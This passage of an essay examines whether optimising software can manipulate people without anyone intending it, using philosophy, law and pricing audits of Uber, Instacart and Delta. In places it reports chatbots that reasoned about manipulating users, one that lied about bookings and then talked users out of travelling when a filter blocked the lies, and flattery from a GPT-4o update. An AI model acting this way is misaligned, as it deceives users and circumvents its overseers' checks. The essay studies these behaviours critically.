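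On this definition, nobody manipulated the travel site's customers before the analyst's discovery, because nobody was trying to hide anything. But Susser and colleagues recognise that an influencer's intentions and the influence's effects are both hard to establish. So in practice they judge whether a strategy is a "manipulative practice", meaning one that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. For example, they don't object on these grounds to Uber's notifications urging drivers to keep working towards an earnings goal, because drivers can see what the notifications are for. They would start to worry if Uber secretly timed the notifications to arrive when drivers had bills to pay.

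Software could learn that timing from data on who keeps driving. By the strict definition, this would not be manipulation unless someone meant to hide it. By the practical standard, it might be manipulation if Uber should have expected it. The practical standard is easier to apply to companies, and it weakens the intention requirement a good deal.

Noggle's earlier account also requires intention. In his 1996 version, manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the relevant ideals, for instance by making a belief false or an emotion inappropriate. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept.

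Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whose view of the ideals counts. Claudia Mills thinks manipulators offer reasons they know to be bad. The travel site's staff had no opinion about their customers' reasons for buying insurance, so they couldn't be manipulators in this sense. Jason Hanna instead asks whether the target's reasons or beliefs are actually faulty. The customers' belief that they had to buy insurance certainly was faulty. But Hanna also thinks that manipulators influence people intentionally, so a faulty belief isn't enough for manipulation.

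Requiring an elaborate intention is a problem even in cases that involve only people. Noggle points out that small children can behave manipulatively before they can make complicated plans. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who don't pay her enough attention. The presents make them feel guilty. This seems manipulative even though Joan never consciously intends it, so anyone who requires a conscious intention has to deny that she is manipulating them.

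Joan may still have an unconscious wish to make her relatives feel guilty, and a child usually wants something. These examples suggest that manipulators needn't understand what they are doing, but they don't show that manipulation can occur when nobody wants anything from the target.

### Accounts that require less

Marcia Baron, another philosopher whose work Noggle discusses, requires only that the manipulator aims to get someone to do something and is reckless about how. The manipulator needn't be aware of this aim. This fits companies quite well, because they usually know what they want customers to do and leave the method to testing. The travel site's staff wanted to sell insurance. On Baron's view, they manipulated customers if it was reckless to adopt a page without finding out why it worked.

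In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk drops both recklessness and hiddenness. On this account, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person has to do so. Klenk originally called this carelessness, but the later article *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that the word misleadingly suggested lazy people, when many manipulators are clever and plan thoroughly.

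Klenk argues that manipulation need not be hidden, because people can often see it happening. A father repeatedly tells his adult daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip even though she knows exactly what he is doing. In another example, a marketing expert called Zaire sees more and more adverts for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows how targeting works and why she is seeing them, but the adverts still make her doubt her decision not to have children.

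Klenk also points out that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would no longer count as manipulation once the target noticed it. The public would then bear much of the burden of being more alert. This seems right, and it matters for software because, if hiddenness were required, a company could defend itself by publishing an explanation that few people read.

But Klenk's account covers too much to be a useful guide to which systems are harmful. Suppose the winning page had sold more insurance because it explained the policy more clearly. The travel site would still have adopted it because it sold more, without caring whether it explained anything. Klenk would have to call this manipulative too, along with nearly every A/B test that measures only sales. He accepts a broad definition and doesn't treat manipulation as inherently wrong. He suspects it is often permissible, as when parents deal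 with young children. So we still need to know which careless influence does harm.

Some accounts of manipulation don't require intention. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, an AI company, proposed one for software that uses language. As Carroll and colleagues describe it, the person's response must benefit the system, which one can check against the system's objective. The influence must also either bypass the person's deliberation or involve a faulty state of mind or a threat of repercussions. The travel site's software isn't a language system, but it would qualify if we extended the definition to it, because the sale advances its objective and the buyer has a false belief. Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition may be too broad, because it could include a story that plays on the reader's emotions.

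Sunstein (2025), in the chapter *Defining Manipulation*, suggests that manipulation is influence that doesn't respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This leaves open whether manipulation requires intention, because disrespect may be an attitude, which software probably lacks, or it may describe how the victim fares. Noggle reports that Sunstein doubts any precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but thinks an approximate one is enough for the law.

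The philosopher Shlomo Cohen goes further and denies that the concept of manipulation has necessary and sufficient conditions. Cohen lists features that make influence more or less manipulative, including an intention to operate someone like a mechanism, a lack of transparency, the exploitation of weaknesses and unwanted effects on the target. The travel page has several of these features but not the intention, so it would be a less typical case than a con artist's trick but might still count as manipulation.

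Carroll and colleagues describe four respects in which cases differ, rather than proposing a definition: whether the system had an incentive to influence people, whether it intended to, whether the influence was covert, and whether it did harm. They think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Zaire is a counterexample, since she doesn't accept the adverts' influence and they don't restrict her options.

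They are less sure that manipulation requires harm, because people might call a paternalistic nudge manipulative even if it does them good. They also reject the view that all intentional influence is manipulative, because software that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn would then count as manipulative.

Of these accounts, Baron's seems to handle companies best. Under it, a company can be manipulative even if its staff never talked about deceiving anyone, but testing two web pages isn't enough to make a seller manipulative. Applying the account requires judging how much care is enough, which is harder with software because people may not be able to anticipate what it will find.

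### Whether the software could have the intention

If manipulation requires an intention, the software itself might have one. Carroll and colleagues say a system has "intent" when we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. They define it this way to separate systematic behaviour from accidents, without taking a position on whether the system is conscious or has moral status.

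They summarise two proposals for making this precise. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner propose, roughly, that an agent intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected the action to serve its own goals at least as well as any alternative. Software that shows each customer the page with the highest predicted sales easily meets these conditions. But an agent can intend an action without intending all of its effects. A person who drives to work, for example, intends to drive but not to wear out the tyres.

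Hal Ashton's proposal, which draws on criminal law, is that a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The travel site's software had 39 other pages it could have shown, can observe sales, predicts more sales from the winning page, and maximises sales. So by Ashton's test, it arguably intends to sell insurance. But it doesn't intend to mislead anyone, because it can't observe whether a customer has misunderstood the page and makes no predictions about this.

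The same is probably true of most systems that learn only from clicks and purchases. A language model is a harder case. In its written reasoning, the therapy chatbot sometimes proposed to manipulate users for their supposed benefit. If that reasoning reflected how it chose its replies, the chatbot would come much closer to meeting Ashton's conditions. But as noted earlier, we can't assume that a model's written reasoning does reflect this.

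Both proposals depend on what the system expects and values, which is often hard to determine by inspecting its internals. Another approach is to test its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this definition could help to measure intent. If a system finds a new way to influence people whenever the old one stops working, its influence looks more like the result of planning.

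One could apply this test to the booking chatbot from the same experiments. When a filter stopped it from lying about bookings, it learned to talk users out of travelling, which is the sort of adaptation the test is meant to detect. But the researchers had retrained the chatbot, so it may be the training process that adapted, not the resulting chatbot. Evolution also produces new ways round obstacles, and few people would say that it intends anything.

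Finding an intention in the software wouldn't show that a person had one. If nobody at the company meant to exploit customers, we would have to judge the staff by what they knew and did. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe, however unpredictable those systems become.

### What the operator knew

The people who run a system may intend to exploit a bias, foresee that the system will exploit it, ignore warning signs, or have no way of knowing. The travel site's staff could be in each of these positions at different times over a year.

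Just after the test, the managers know that the page sells more insurance, but not why. If nothing about the page or their past experience suggests that customers are misunderstanding it, they can't reasonably be expected to know. Then customers begin to phone for refunds, saying they thought they had to buy the insurance. A manager who has these calls logged as routine refunds and looks no further is ignoring warning signs.

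Once the analyst has tested the word "optional", the company can foresee that about 3,500 people a month will buy insurance by mistake if it keeps the page. It might regret this but keep the page for the revenue. If it then asks its designers to make the insurance look even more compulsory, it intends people to make the mistake.

A company that only foresees that a page will mislead customers can look the same from outside as one that intends it to, because both keep the page. If customers stopped making the mistake, the first company would accept the lost sales or look for another source of revenue, while the second would look for a new way to confuse people.

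Real cases don't always fit neatly into intended or unintended manipulation. OpenAI had a vague warning when expert testers said the GPT-4o update felt slightly off, and it reversed the update within days of release. If the FTC's account of Amazon is accurate, executives who rejected clearer pages knew that people were signing up for Prime by mistake. The FTC also claims that some of the designs were meant to cause these mistakes.

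A company also has some control over what it knows. The travel site could easily have tested the effect of the word "optional" on the first day. If it never does, it can truthfully say for years that it doesn't know why the page works. Courts in England and the United States often treat people who deliberately avoid learning something much like people who know it. But that doctrine applies only if the person suspects the truth, so it wouldn't cover staff who never wondered. For them, the relevant question is whether a careful company would have checked.

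### Three cases

The accounts differ most when nobody understands why the page works. They reach largely the same conclusion once the company has learned why and kept the page, even though the page, the software and the customers' losses are unchanged.

The example of a slot machine helps distinguish a machine's intentions from those of the people behind it. Many modern machines play cheerful music when a player bets a dollar and gets 30 cents back, which makes a loss feel like a win. The machine doesn't plan or learn, but people designed it and a casino decided where to put it. The table is based on the assumption that the designers chose the music because it keeps people playing.

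| Account | Page nobody understands | Page kept after the discovery | Slot machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | No, because nobody meant to hide anything | Yes, if the company means to keep customers in the dark | Yes for the music, if players don't realise what it does |
| Baron | Only if adopting it was reckless | Yes | Yes |
| Klenk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, because the machine has no objective of its own |

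By Carroll and colleagues' four criteria, the unexplained page involves an incentive, covert influence and probably harm, but no clear intent. The slot machine has no incentive or intent of its own, because nobody trained it to maximise anything. Gamblers can clearly still be manipulated, because people can build their own intentions into a machine. We will miss such cases if we look only at the machine.

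Designers don't always want what their software does, and assuming that they do is the opposite mistake. The travel site's staff chose only the measure of success, unlike slot machine designers, who choose the music. To tell these cases apart, we need to know who or what came up with the feature and why it was kept.

### Whether it is just a defect

A critic might say that a system that harms people without anyone intending it is defective, not manipulative. If a car's brakes fail from a fault nobody knew about, the maker may have to pay for the damage, but it hasn't attacked anyone. On this view, the travel site should fix its page and refund its customers, and calling the fault manipulation only adds an unfair accusation.

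The critic is right about blame. Someone who had no way of knowing about a mistake shouldn't be treated like someone who planned it, and "manipulation" usually implies that a person did something wrong. But brake failures lose the maker money and customers, so it has a strong reason to look for them. The confusing page, by contrast, earns the travel site about $52,500 a month from mistaken purchases, so an optimiser will keep it and may learn to use similar layouts elsewhere. Treating it as an ordinary defect would make us too confident that the company will find and fix it.

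The choice of word also matters less than it may seem. Noggle cites the philosopher Anne Barnhill, who argues that in applied ethics we often do better to identify the feature of an influence that bothers people and ask whether that feature is a problem. Here the feature is that a company profits from a mistake and has no reason to correct it, and we can object to that whether or not we call it manipulation.

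### Whether "whatever works" is already a guilty instruction

The opposite objection is that someone did intend something bad. If a sales manager tells staff to hit their targets, adding "I don't care how", and one of them lies to a customer, we would blame the manager too. A company that tells software to maximise revenue by any means has arguably given the same instruction.

How convincing this is depends on what the software can do. A bakery that tests two window displays has also decided to keep whatever sells more, but a window display can do little more than tempt people to buy cakes. A chatbot that can say anything to millions of people, including people in distress, has far more ways to do harm. The company is also more culpable for the instruction if it has good evidence of what might happen. The experiments with simulated users appeared in 2024 and OpenAI published its account of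 the GPT-4o update in 2025, so a developer who now trains a chatbot on users' ratings without checking for flattery has much less of an excuse.

Even then, the developer has been reckless, which is different from intending to exploit anyone. The objection therefore doesn't refute the argument that manipulation doesn't require intent. People who raise the objection can agree that exploitation may be unintended and add that someone may still be to blame. Noggle mentions the similar possibility of calling an algorithm manipulative when its designer didn't take enough care to prevent manipulation.

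Companies can take such care without giving up optimisation. The travel site could require an explanation before adopting any page that sells much more than the others, or count refund requests against a page in the test. Neither step would catch every manipulative page, but a company that took both could more credibly say it was not reckless.

### How the law treats intention and effect

Legislators have chosen differently between these views. The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. A company can therefore break the law without intending to distort anyone's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

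But the same ban applies only to techniques that are subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative", which seems to make intention relevant again. The Act's preamble says that a provider needn't have intended significant harm. In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission also interprets "purposefully" broadly, and accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without its provider intending it. The guidelines don't bind courts, so it is unclear how broadly judges will interpret the word.

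A separate ban in the Act doesn't contain that word. It covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour in a harmful way. This is closer to a pure test of effects, but it doesn't protect people from biases that nearly everyone has, such as overlooking the cents in a price. The requirement of significant harm will also exclude many cases in which each person loses only a few dollars.

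In the United States, the FTC can act against unfair practices without proving intent. It has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury. Together, the travel site's customers lose up to $52,500 a month, less whatever the insurance was worth to them. The company would probably argue that customers could have avoided the charge by reading the page more carefully. The analyst's test would be good evidence against that argument, because it shows how many people failed to do so.

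Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who notes that most American laws on deceptive trading don't require proof of intent, but that courts still treat it as important evidence. Willis also warns that personalisation may produce so many versions of a page or advert that a company can't monitor them all, or recover them later for a court. If nobody can reconstruct what customers saw, a legal test based on effects is of little use.

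Financial law is divided too. According to Carroll and colleagues, market manipulation requires intent in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. They add that removing intent from criminal law isn't straightforward. That is understandable, because a prison sentence for an effect nobody could have foreseen would be much harder to justify than an order to change a web page and refund customers.

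Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, supports a moral right against manipulation but worries that a legal one could be too vague or too broad. He suggests starting with bans on the most egregious practices, and compares some manipulation to theft. The comparison fits cases where a company knows what it is doing. Someone who picks up the wrong umbrella by accident isn't a thief but still has to give it back. The same could apply to money a company earned from a mistake it didn't know about.

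Bans on particular practices are clearer than a general test and easier to enforce. But lawmakers can only ban practices that somebody has already noticed. A ban on fake countdown clocks would not stop software from finding a layout that hurries people in some other way, so specific bans would work best alongside a test based on injury.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Competition law has a similar problem with unintended outcomes, even when buyers make no mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and three other economists simulated sellers that set their prices by Q-learning, the trial-and-error method described earlier. They programmed each algorithm to maximise only its own seller's profit. The algorithms couldn't communicate, and nobody programmed them to cooperate.

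The pricing algorithms nevertheless learned to keep prices well above the competitive level, and typically gained between 70% and 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its own price too, which made undercutting unprofitable, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The algorithms took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this in a simple, stable market, so the result may not apply to real markets.

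The simulated buyers knew what they were getting and what it cost, so the software didn't exploit a bias. But it did find a harmful strategy that its designers had neither described nor requested. American law prohibits price-fixing only if there is an agreement, so two companies whose software independently arrived at high prices may have done nothing illegal, even if their customers pay almost as much as they would to a cartel.

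## What is documented about pricing platforms

Researchers outside a company can rarely inspect its pricing software. They compare the prices that different people see, and read what executives tell investors, regulators and journalists. This work has shown that people often see different prices for the same thing. To find out whether a company exploits a bias without meaning to, we have to ask three more questions about each case:

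1. Did the price depend on behaviour data?
2. Did the company gain from a mistake, and not from the customer's need, wealth or lack of alternatives?
3. What did the people who ran the system know and want?

### Uber and the dying phone battery

Under surge pricing, Uber charges a multiple of its normal fare when too many people want rides. Keith Chen, then Uber's head of economic research, explained the psychology behind it in an interview for NPR's *This Is Your Brain On Uber* (2016). According to Business Insider's *You're more likely to order a pricey Uber ride*, Chen said that one of the strongest predictors of whether someone will accept a surge fare is how much battery their phone has left. People whose phones are about to die need to get home now, while those with a full battery may wait 10 or 15 minutes for the fare to fall.

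The app reads the battery level to decide when to switch to power-saving mode. The security company Sophos reported at the time that Chen said Uber does not use the battery level to raise fares. Later versions of the story often leave out this denial. When the New York City Council passed a ban on personalised pricing in November 2026, it said a ride-share company's economist had revealed that the app increases prices when the battery is low. Wilkins quotes the council's statement without correcting it in *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*.

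In 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Dernière Heure* requested the same Brussels ride on two iPhones. The phone with 84% battery showed a fare of €16.60, and the one with 12% showed €17.56, about 6% more. Uber again denied that battery level affects its fares.

A test with two phones can't show whether battery level affects the fare. If fares vary from phone to phone for unrelated reasons, the phone with less battery will show the higher fare about half the time. Fares do vary. A much larger American test in 2026 found groups of prices at least 5% apart on all 30 routes. A better experiment would assign battery levels at random to many phones in one place. If quotes for the same trip had a standard deviation of 15%, the experiment would need about 100 phones at each battery level to reliably detect a 6% difference in the average fare.

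Even if Uber did charge more when a battery was low, it would mostly be profiting from need. Like Locke's captain, someone who may soon be stranded with a dead phone has a good reason to pay.

A better candidate for a bias came up in the same interview. According to Sophos, Uber had found that people were more likely to take a ride at 2.1 times the normal fare than at 2.0 times. There is no obvious good reason to prefer the higher fare. Perhaps riders suspect that a round multiple is made up rather than calculated. Software trained on accepted fares could learn to skip 2.0 without any theory of why this works, but there is no public evidence that Uber's software did. Around 2016, Uber began showing riders a single up-front fare.

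### The 2026 audit of Uber and Lyft

Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026) describes that larger test. In March and April 2026, 174 volunteers checked fares on the same routes, usually within six minutes of each other. On the 30 routes they checked remotely, the median gap between the lowest and highest groups of prices was 42.4%.

The consumer organisation first put this figure at 49.8%, so the Los Angeles Times article *Uber, Lyft accused of charging different fees for the same rides* (2026) gives it as 50%. Uber then matched the anonymised test data to its own records, identified the volunteers and found that three had made errors. One had looked up pre-booked trips, which usually cost more.

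Both companies acknowledge using personal data to offer discounts and promotions, but they deny using it to set base fares. Consumer Reports doesn't dispute this denial. In at least one of its examples, discounts account for most of the difference in fares. In Phoenix, 18 volunteers checked an Uber fare during the same minute. Their base fares ranged from about $55 to $60, a 9% difference, but after discounts the fares ranged from $41.21 to $56.96, a 38% difference.

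Market conditions may explain much of the variation in base fares. Consumer Reports could not control for the supply of drivers, estimated arrival times or riders' exact locations. Uber says two trips requested at slightly different moments are not the same trip. Lyft says dozens of people checking one route may have pushed up the fare, but experts Consumer Reports consulted doubted that so few people could do this in large cities.

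Tests comparing ride fares for people in the same place have given mixed results. In CBS News' *Traffic, distance and algorithms*, eight people requested five rides with their phones side by side, and the fares often differed by only a couple of cents. But when ten volunteers for Consumer Reports bought the same airport trip in Portland, they got eight different prices, a few of which included discounts.

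None of these tests compared riders who are prone to a mistake with riders who aren't, so we can't tell from the gaps in fares whether anyone profited from that mistake. The audit's findings on discounts are more relevant. In Florida, a volunteer, Tessa, saw a fare of $65.95 next to a crossed-out price of $82.08. Another volunteer saw $65.95 with no mention of a discount, and 40 riders on the route saw fares within a few cents of that. If $65.95 was the ordinary fare, anyone who booked because they thought they were saving $16 made a mistake. Consumer Reports judged 12.4% of the advertised discounts in its tests to be fake in this way.

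Uber and Lyft deny offering fake discounts. Uber says that when one rider's discounted fare matches another's full fare, the two fares were different before the discount. It also says that a crossed-out price with the label "Fares lower than usual" is a comparison with past fares, not a discount. Chen, who now teaches at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Consumer Reports that its data do show a baseline price. Chen's reading seems more natural when dozens of people see nearly the same fare.

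But the volunteers only recorded what they saw, so we don't know how many riders a crossed-out price persuades. We also don't know how the software chooses that price. An engineer may have written a rule that inflates it, or the software may have learned which comparisons lead to more bookings. The companies' patents don't settle this, because the apps may not use the methods they describe. Lyft's patents cover a score for willingness to pay, and Uber's cover inferences from how someone walks or holds their phone.

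### Instacart's price experiments

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, has confirmed that it ran price experiments on its customers. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025) describes a study in which 437 volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items in their Instacart carts at the same time in September 2025. Groundwork, an economic think tank, ran the study with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union.

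In usable data from 193 people shopping at five stores, 74% of items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was 13% above the lowest on average, and 23% above it at most. The price of a dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington, D.C., ranged from $3.99 to $4.79.

The total for a whole basket varied by about 7%, which the researchers convert into about $1,200 a year for a household of four. But the $1,200 is roughly the gap between always getting the highest total and always getting the lowest. If Instacart regularly reassigned households at random, each would sometimes get the lower prices, and their yearly totals would differ much less.

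The study found no proof that Instacart targeted individuals. Prices differed little by age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Some press coverage nevertheless reported that prices depended on customers' profiles. Instacart says it assigned shoppers at random and never used personal data or behaviour to set the prices in these tests. A study of 193 volunteers could have missed subtle targeting. But a company testing prices would also want to assign shoppers at random, because it could then attribute a difference in sales to the price.

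Behaviour data therefore mattered after the experiment rather than before it. Eversight, a pricing software company that Instacart bought in 2022, helped retailers find out how sales responded to different prices. Instacart claimed that this could increase stores' sales by 1% to 3% and the extra profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%. In 2024 its chief executive told investors that the algorithms helped identify the kinds of product for which customers were more price-sensitive. If retailers then raise prices where sales hold up, all their later customers bear the cost, not only the people in the experiment.

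Sales may hold up at a higher price because people like the product enough to pay more, or because they don't look at the price. Instacart told retailers in its marketing that shoppers didn't know they were in an experiment and that the price changes were negligible. Jacobs reports in *Instacart's algorithm is quietly charging people different prices for the same groceries* that another Instacart tool, "smart rounding", tested how sensitive people were to small adjustments. Such a tool could find that sales of eggs drop when the price passes $4, which would be left-digit bias. But the volunteers stopped before buying anything, so their screenshots can't show what the software learned about demand.

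Some of the screenshots show an experiment that could isolate the mistake of buying something because its discount looks larger. At a Safeway in Seattle, everyone saw the same price of $3.99 for a box of crackers, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.93 for some people and $5.99 or $6.69 for others. Any difference in sales would therefore come from how good the deal looked. The researchers could not find out why the original prices differed, and nobody has published the sales.

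Instacart's programme was meant to help retailers learn what prices customers would pay, according to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). There is no sign that anyone cared how much of customers' willingness to pay came from inattention.

Instacart initially said that retailers set their own prices, but Target told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added a charge, and that it had been testing how large the charge should be.

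On 22 December 2025 Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests. It said that families shopping for the same items at the same store at the same time now see the same prices. Retailers can still charge different prices at different stores, and companies that make groceries can still fund targeted promotions. Instacart had told the researchers that those companies may use behavioural data to decide who gets discounts.

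The tests also drew the attention of the FTC, which reportedly demanded information about Eversight, according to Kundu (2025), in *Instacart says it doesn't manipulate prices using AI*. Instacart also agreed that month to pay $60 million in an FTC settlement, but this concerned refunds, "free delivery" that came with service fees, and paid subscriptions that people hadn't clearly agreed to. The subscriptions are closer to exploiting a bias than anything the volunteers found, because a company can profit from people's tendency to stick with a default.

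### Delta's fares

In July 2025 Glen Hauenstein, the president of Delta Air Lines, told investors that AI was helping to set about 3% of the airline's domestic fares, and that Delta wanted to reach 20% by the end of the year. The software came from an Israeli company called Fetcherr. Hauenstein had earlier told investors that Delta would eventually have a price for a flight available "to you, the individual".

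Three American senators asked Delta whether it planned to charge each passenger as much as that passenger would pay. Delta replied that it had never used, tested or planned any fare product that targets customers with individual prices based on personal data. It said its pricing software works with aggregated data, such as demand for a route, and helps the staff who set fares.

The two statements conflict if Hauenstein meant a price for a particular person, but not if he meant a price that any passenger would see at a particular moment. Neither statement is strong evidence of how the software works, because an executive has a reason to make it sound powerful to investors and a company has a reason to make it sound harmless to senators.

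Even very precise fares could reflect travellers' need and wealth more than their mistakes. Someone who has to fly to a funeral tomorrow will accept a high fare because they have no good alternative. Pricing software would exploit a bias only if it gained revenue from a mistake, such as a traveller's false belief that the fare is about to rise. There is no public evidence that Delta's software does this, or that anyone at Delta wanted it to.

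### What the FTC's study can support

The FTC (2025) compelled companies that sell pricing and targeting tools to hand over documents. Its staff published their first findings in January 2025, based on documents from Mastercard, Accenture, McKinsey and three specialist software companies. Together, the six had at least 250 clients, including grocery stores, clothing retailers and online casinos.

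The staff found that some of these tools can use very detailed behaviour data, such as mouse movements, abandoned shopping carts and how much of a video someone watched. They illustrated what the tools could do with several examples:

- A shop shows new parents more expensive baby thermometers, or infers that someone who chooses fast delivery of infant formula is in a hurry and won't mind paying more.
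- A car dealership labels someone a first-time buyer, assumes they know less about their options and promotes particular loans or maintenance products to them.
- A betting site notices that a visitor is hesitating and shows a pop-up of popular sporting events to get them to stay and place a bet.

The hurried parent has a real need, while the car buyer may lack information. The betting example comes closest to exploiting a bias, because the visitor seems about to make a choice that the site then tries to reverse. But some people hesitate only because they are looking for the right match.

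The FTC said it had to protect the companies' trade secrets, so all of the examples are hypothetical. The staff may have found real cases, but the study isn't evidence that any shop overcharged new parents. The staff also hadn't yet worked out how the tools affect prices. According to the companies' documents, the tools increased revenue by 2% to 5%, but this could come from higher prices, more sales or both. Some of the companies objected to the suggestion that their tools set individual prices.

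Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to publishing hypothetical examples instead of robust findings while the study was unfinished. His objection to the evidence was fair, but the public never got the fuller account he said should replace them. According to Groundwork Collaborative, the Trump administration shelved the investigation.

### Princeton Review's prices by postcode

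A company can charge one group of people more without intending to and without exploiting a mistake they make. For *The Tiger Mom Tax* (2015), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica entered every American postcode into the website of Princeton Review, which sells tutoring for college entrance exams. One online tutoring package cost from $6,600 to $8,400, depending on the postcode.

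Princeton Review's Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to live where the price was higher. Living in richer places did not fully explain this. In one part of Queens, New York, about 70% of residents were Asian and the median household income was below the national figure, but the company's website quoted the highest price. Princeton Review said it based prices on its costs and on competition in each area, and that any difference in impact was incidental.

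This explanation could be true. If the company charged more wherever it had fewer competitors, and more Asian families happened to live there, the disparity would appear without anyone thinking about race. One can still object to the result, especially for a course that people take online.

But the disparity doesn't show why some customers are willing to pay more. A family that pays $8,400 because the tutoring is worth it to them and nobody nearby offers anything cheaper hasn't made a mistake. We would have evidence of exploitation if parents in the expensive areas overestimated how much tutoring raises scores and would have paid less after seeing accurate figures. We can't determine this from ProPublica's data, and the pricing depended on location, not on any record of what individual customers had done.

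### Fees that appear at the checkout

The strongest evidence that a platform gained from buyers' mistakes comes from the StubHub experiment on hidden fees that Blake and colleagues analysed. The experiment did not involve personalised prices. StubHub used behaviour data only to compare two randomly chosen groups, so a greater need for tickets or a higher income could not explain why the group with hidden fees spent more. Staff knew they were hiding the fees, but we don't know whether they thought of the extra spending as a mistake.

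According to the website Deceptive Patterns, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued StubHub in August 2024 for misleading consumers with hidden fees, countdown timers and other tactics. Since May 2025 an FTC rule has required sellers of event tickets and short-term lodging to include mandatory fees in the price from the start, and a seller can break this rule without intending to mislead anyone.

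### How rare individual prices are

One-to-one pricing, in which software gives each person their own price for the same thing, seems to be rare. In 2018, researchers working for the European Commission sent mystery shoppers to 160 websites selling televisions, shoes, hotel rooms and flights. When the shoppers let the websites track them, the price of an identical product changed in only 6% of cases, and the median change was less than 1.6%. But 61% of the websites changed the order in which they showed products.

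In the American audits, it was also more common for groups of people to see the same price than for everyone to see a different one. At one Target in Minnesota, nearly all the Instacart shoppers fell into seven groups. On one Uber route in New York City, 17 riders saw fares within two cents of each other. There were exceptions, such as a Lyft route in Kansas City with 29 prices for 55 people.

Companies also have practical reasons to avoid individual prices. Customers get angry when they find out, and the data may be poor. According to The Blaze's *Seattle votes to ban grocery 'surveillance pricing'* (2026), Consumer Reports obtained the 62-page profile that the supermarket chain Kroger held on one customer, and it was wrong about the customer's gender, income, education and household size. Software can still make good predictions from purchases alone, so such errors give customers only limited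 protection.

However, the claim that individual prices are rare depends on what counts as a price. Kroger says it personalises discounts but not underlying prices, much as Uber and Lyft do. If a shop sets the standard price at $10 and sends a $2 coupon to everyone except its most loyal customers, those customers pay more because of their data. In one of the FTC's examples, a pharmacy leaves regular customers out of a promotion because they will probably buy anyway.

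Discounts are also becoming more common in ride-hailing. Researchers at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, told Consumer Reports that the share of Lyft rides with an advertised discount rose from 1.9% in 2023 to 21.25% in 2025, while Uber's rose from 8.5% to 11.67%. We don't know how many of these discounts were personalised. But audits that covered only base fares would miss the part of the price that companies admit to personalising.

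Personalised discounts can be good for customers. In a study mentioned by Consumer Reports, two business professors in Chicago estimated in 2017 that personalised prices would raise one company's profits by 55% and lower the price for more than 60% of its customers. Whether anyone exploits a bias depends on why the other customers are willing to pay more, and we can't tell that from the size of their discount.

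### What the new laws prohibit

Most American laws on personalised pricing are less than two years old. New York State's, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Instacart put such a notice on some of its store pages, though it said its price tests were random. It explained that it uses delivery addresses to calculate fees and offers some personalised incentives, according to Reuters' *N.Y. AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Price Test Info* (2026).

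A shopper who sees such a notice can't tell whether their data raised the price, lowered it or affected only the delivery fee. New York's attorney general complained in January 2026 that Instacart had made the notice too hard to find, and demanded details of its experiments. The law applies whether or not Instacart meant to mislead anyone.

Other places have gone further and banned some uses of personal data in pricing. In 2026, Maryland and Connecticut became the first states to do so. In July, New Jersey banned the use of personal data to set grocery prices, including data from cameras and sensors in shops, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). The state also froze new electronic shelf labels for a year, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). Seattle's council passed a ban for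 large grocery retailers in September, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle City Council passes ban on AI grocery 'surveillance pricing'*.

New York City's ban is broader, covering goods and services in general. The council passed it by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November 2026, and the mayor has indicated he will sign it. It takes effect a year after it becomes law. A similar state bill was awaiting the governor's signature in late November, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026).

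The city's ban applies when an algorithm uses personal data to offer different customers different prices for the same thing. Each violation can cost up to $1,000. The city doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to exploit anyone, or that the customer made a mistake or paid too much. But companies that supply pricing software are exempt unless they show "reckless disregard" of their clients' violations. This standard is close to the recklessness in Marcia Baron's account of manipulation.

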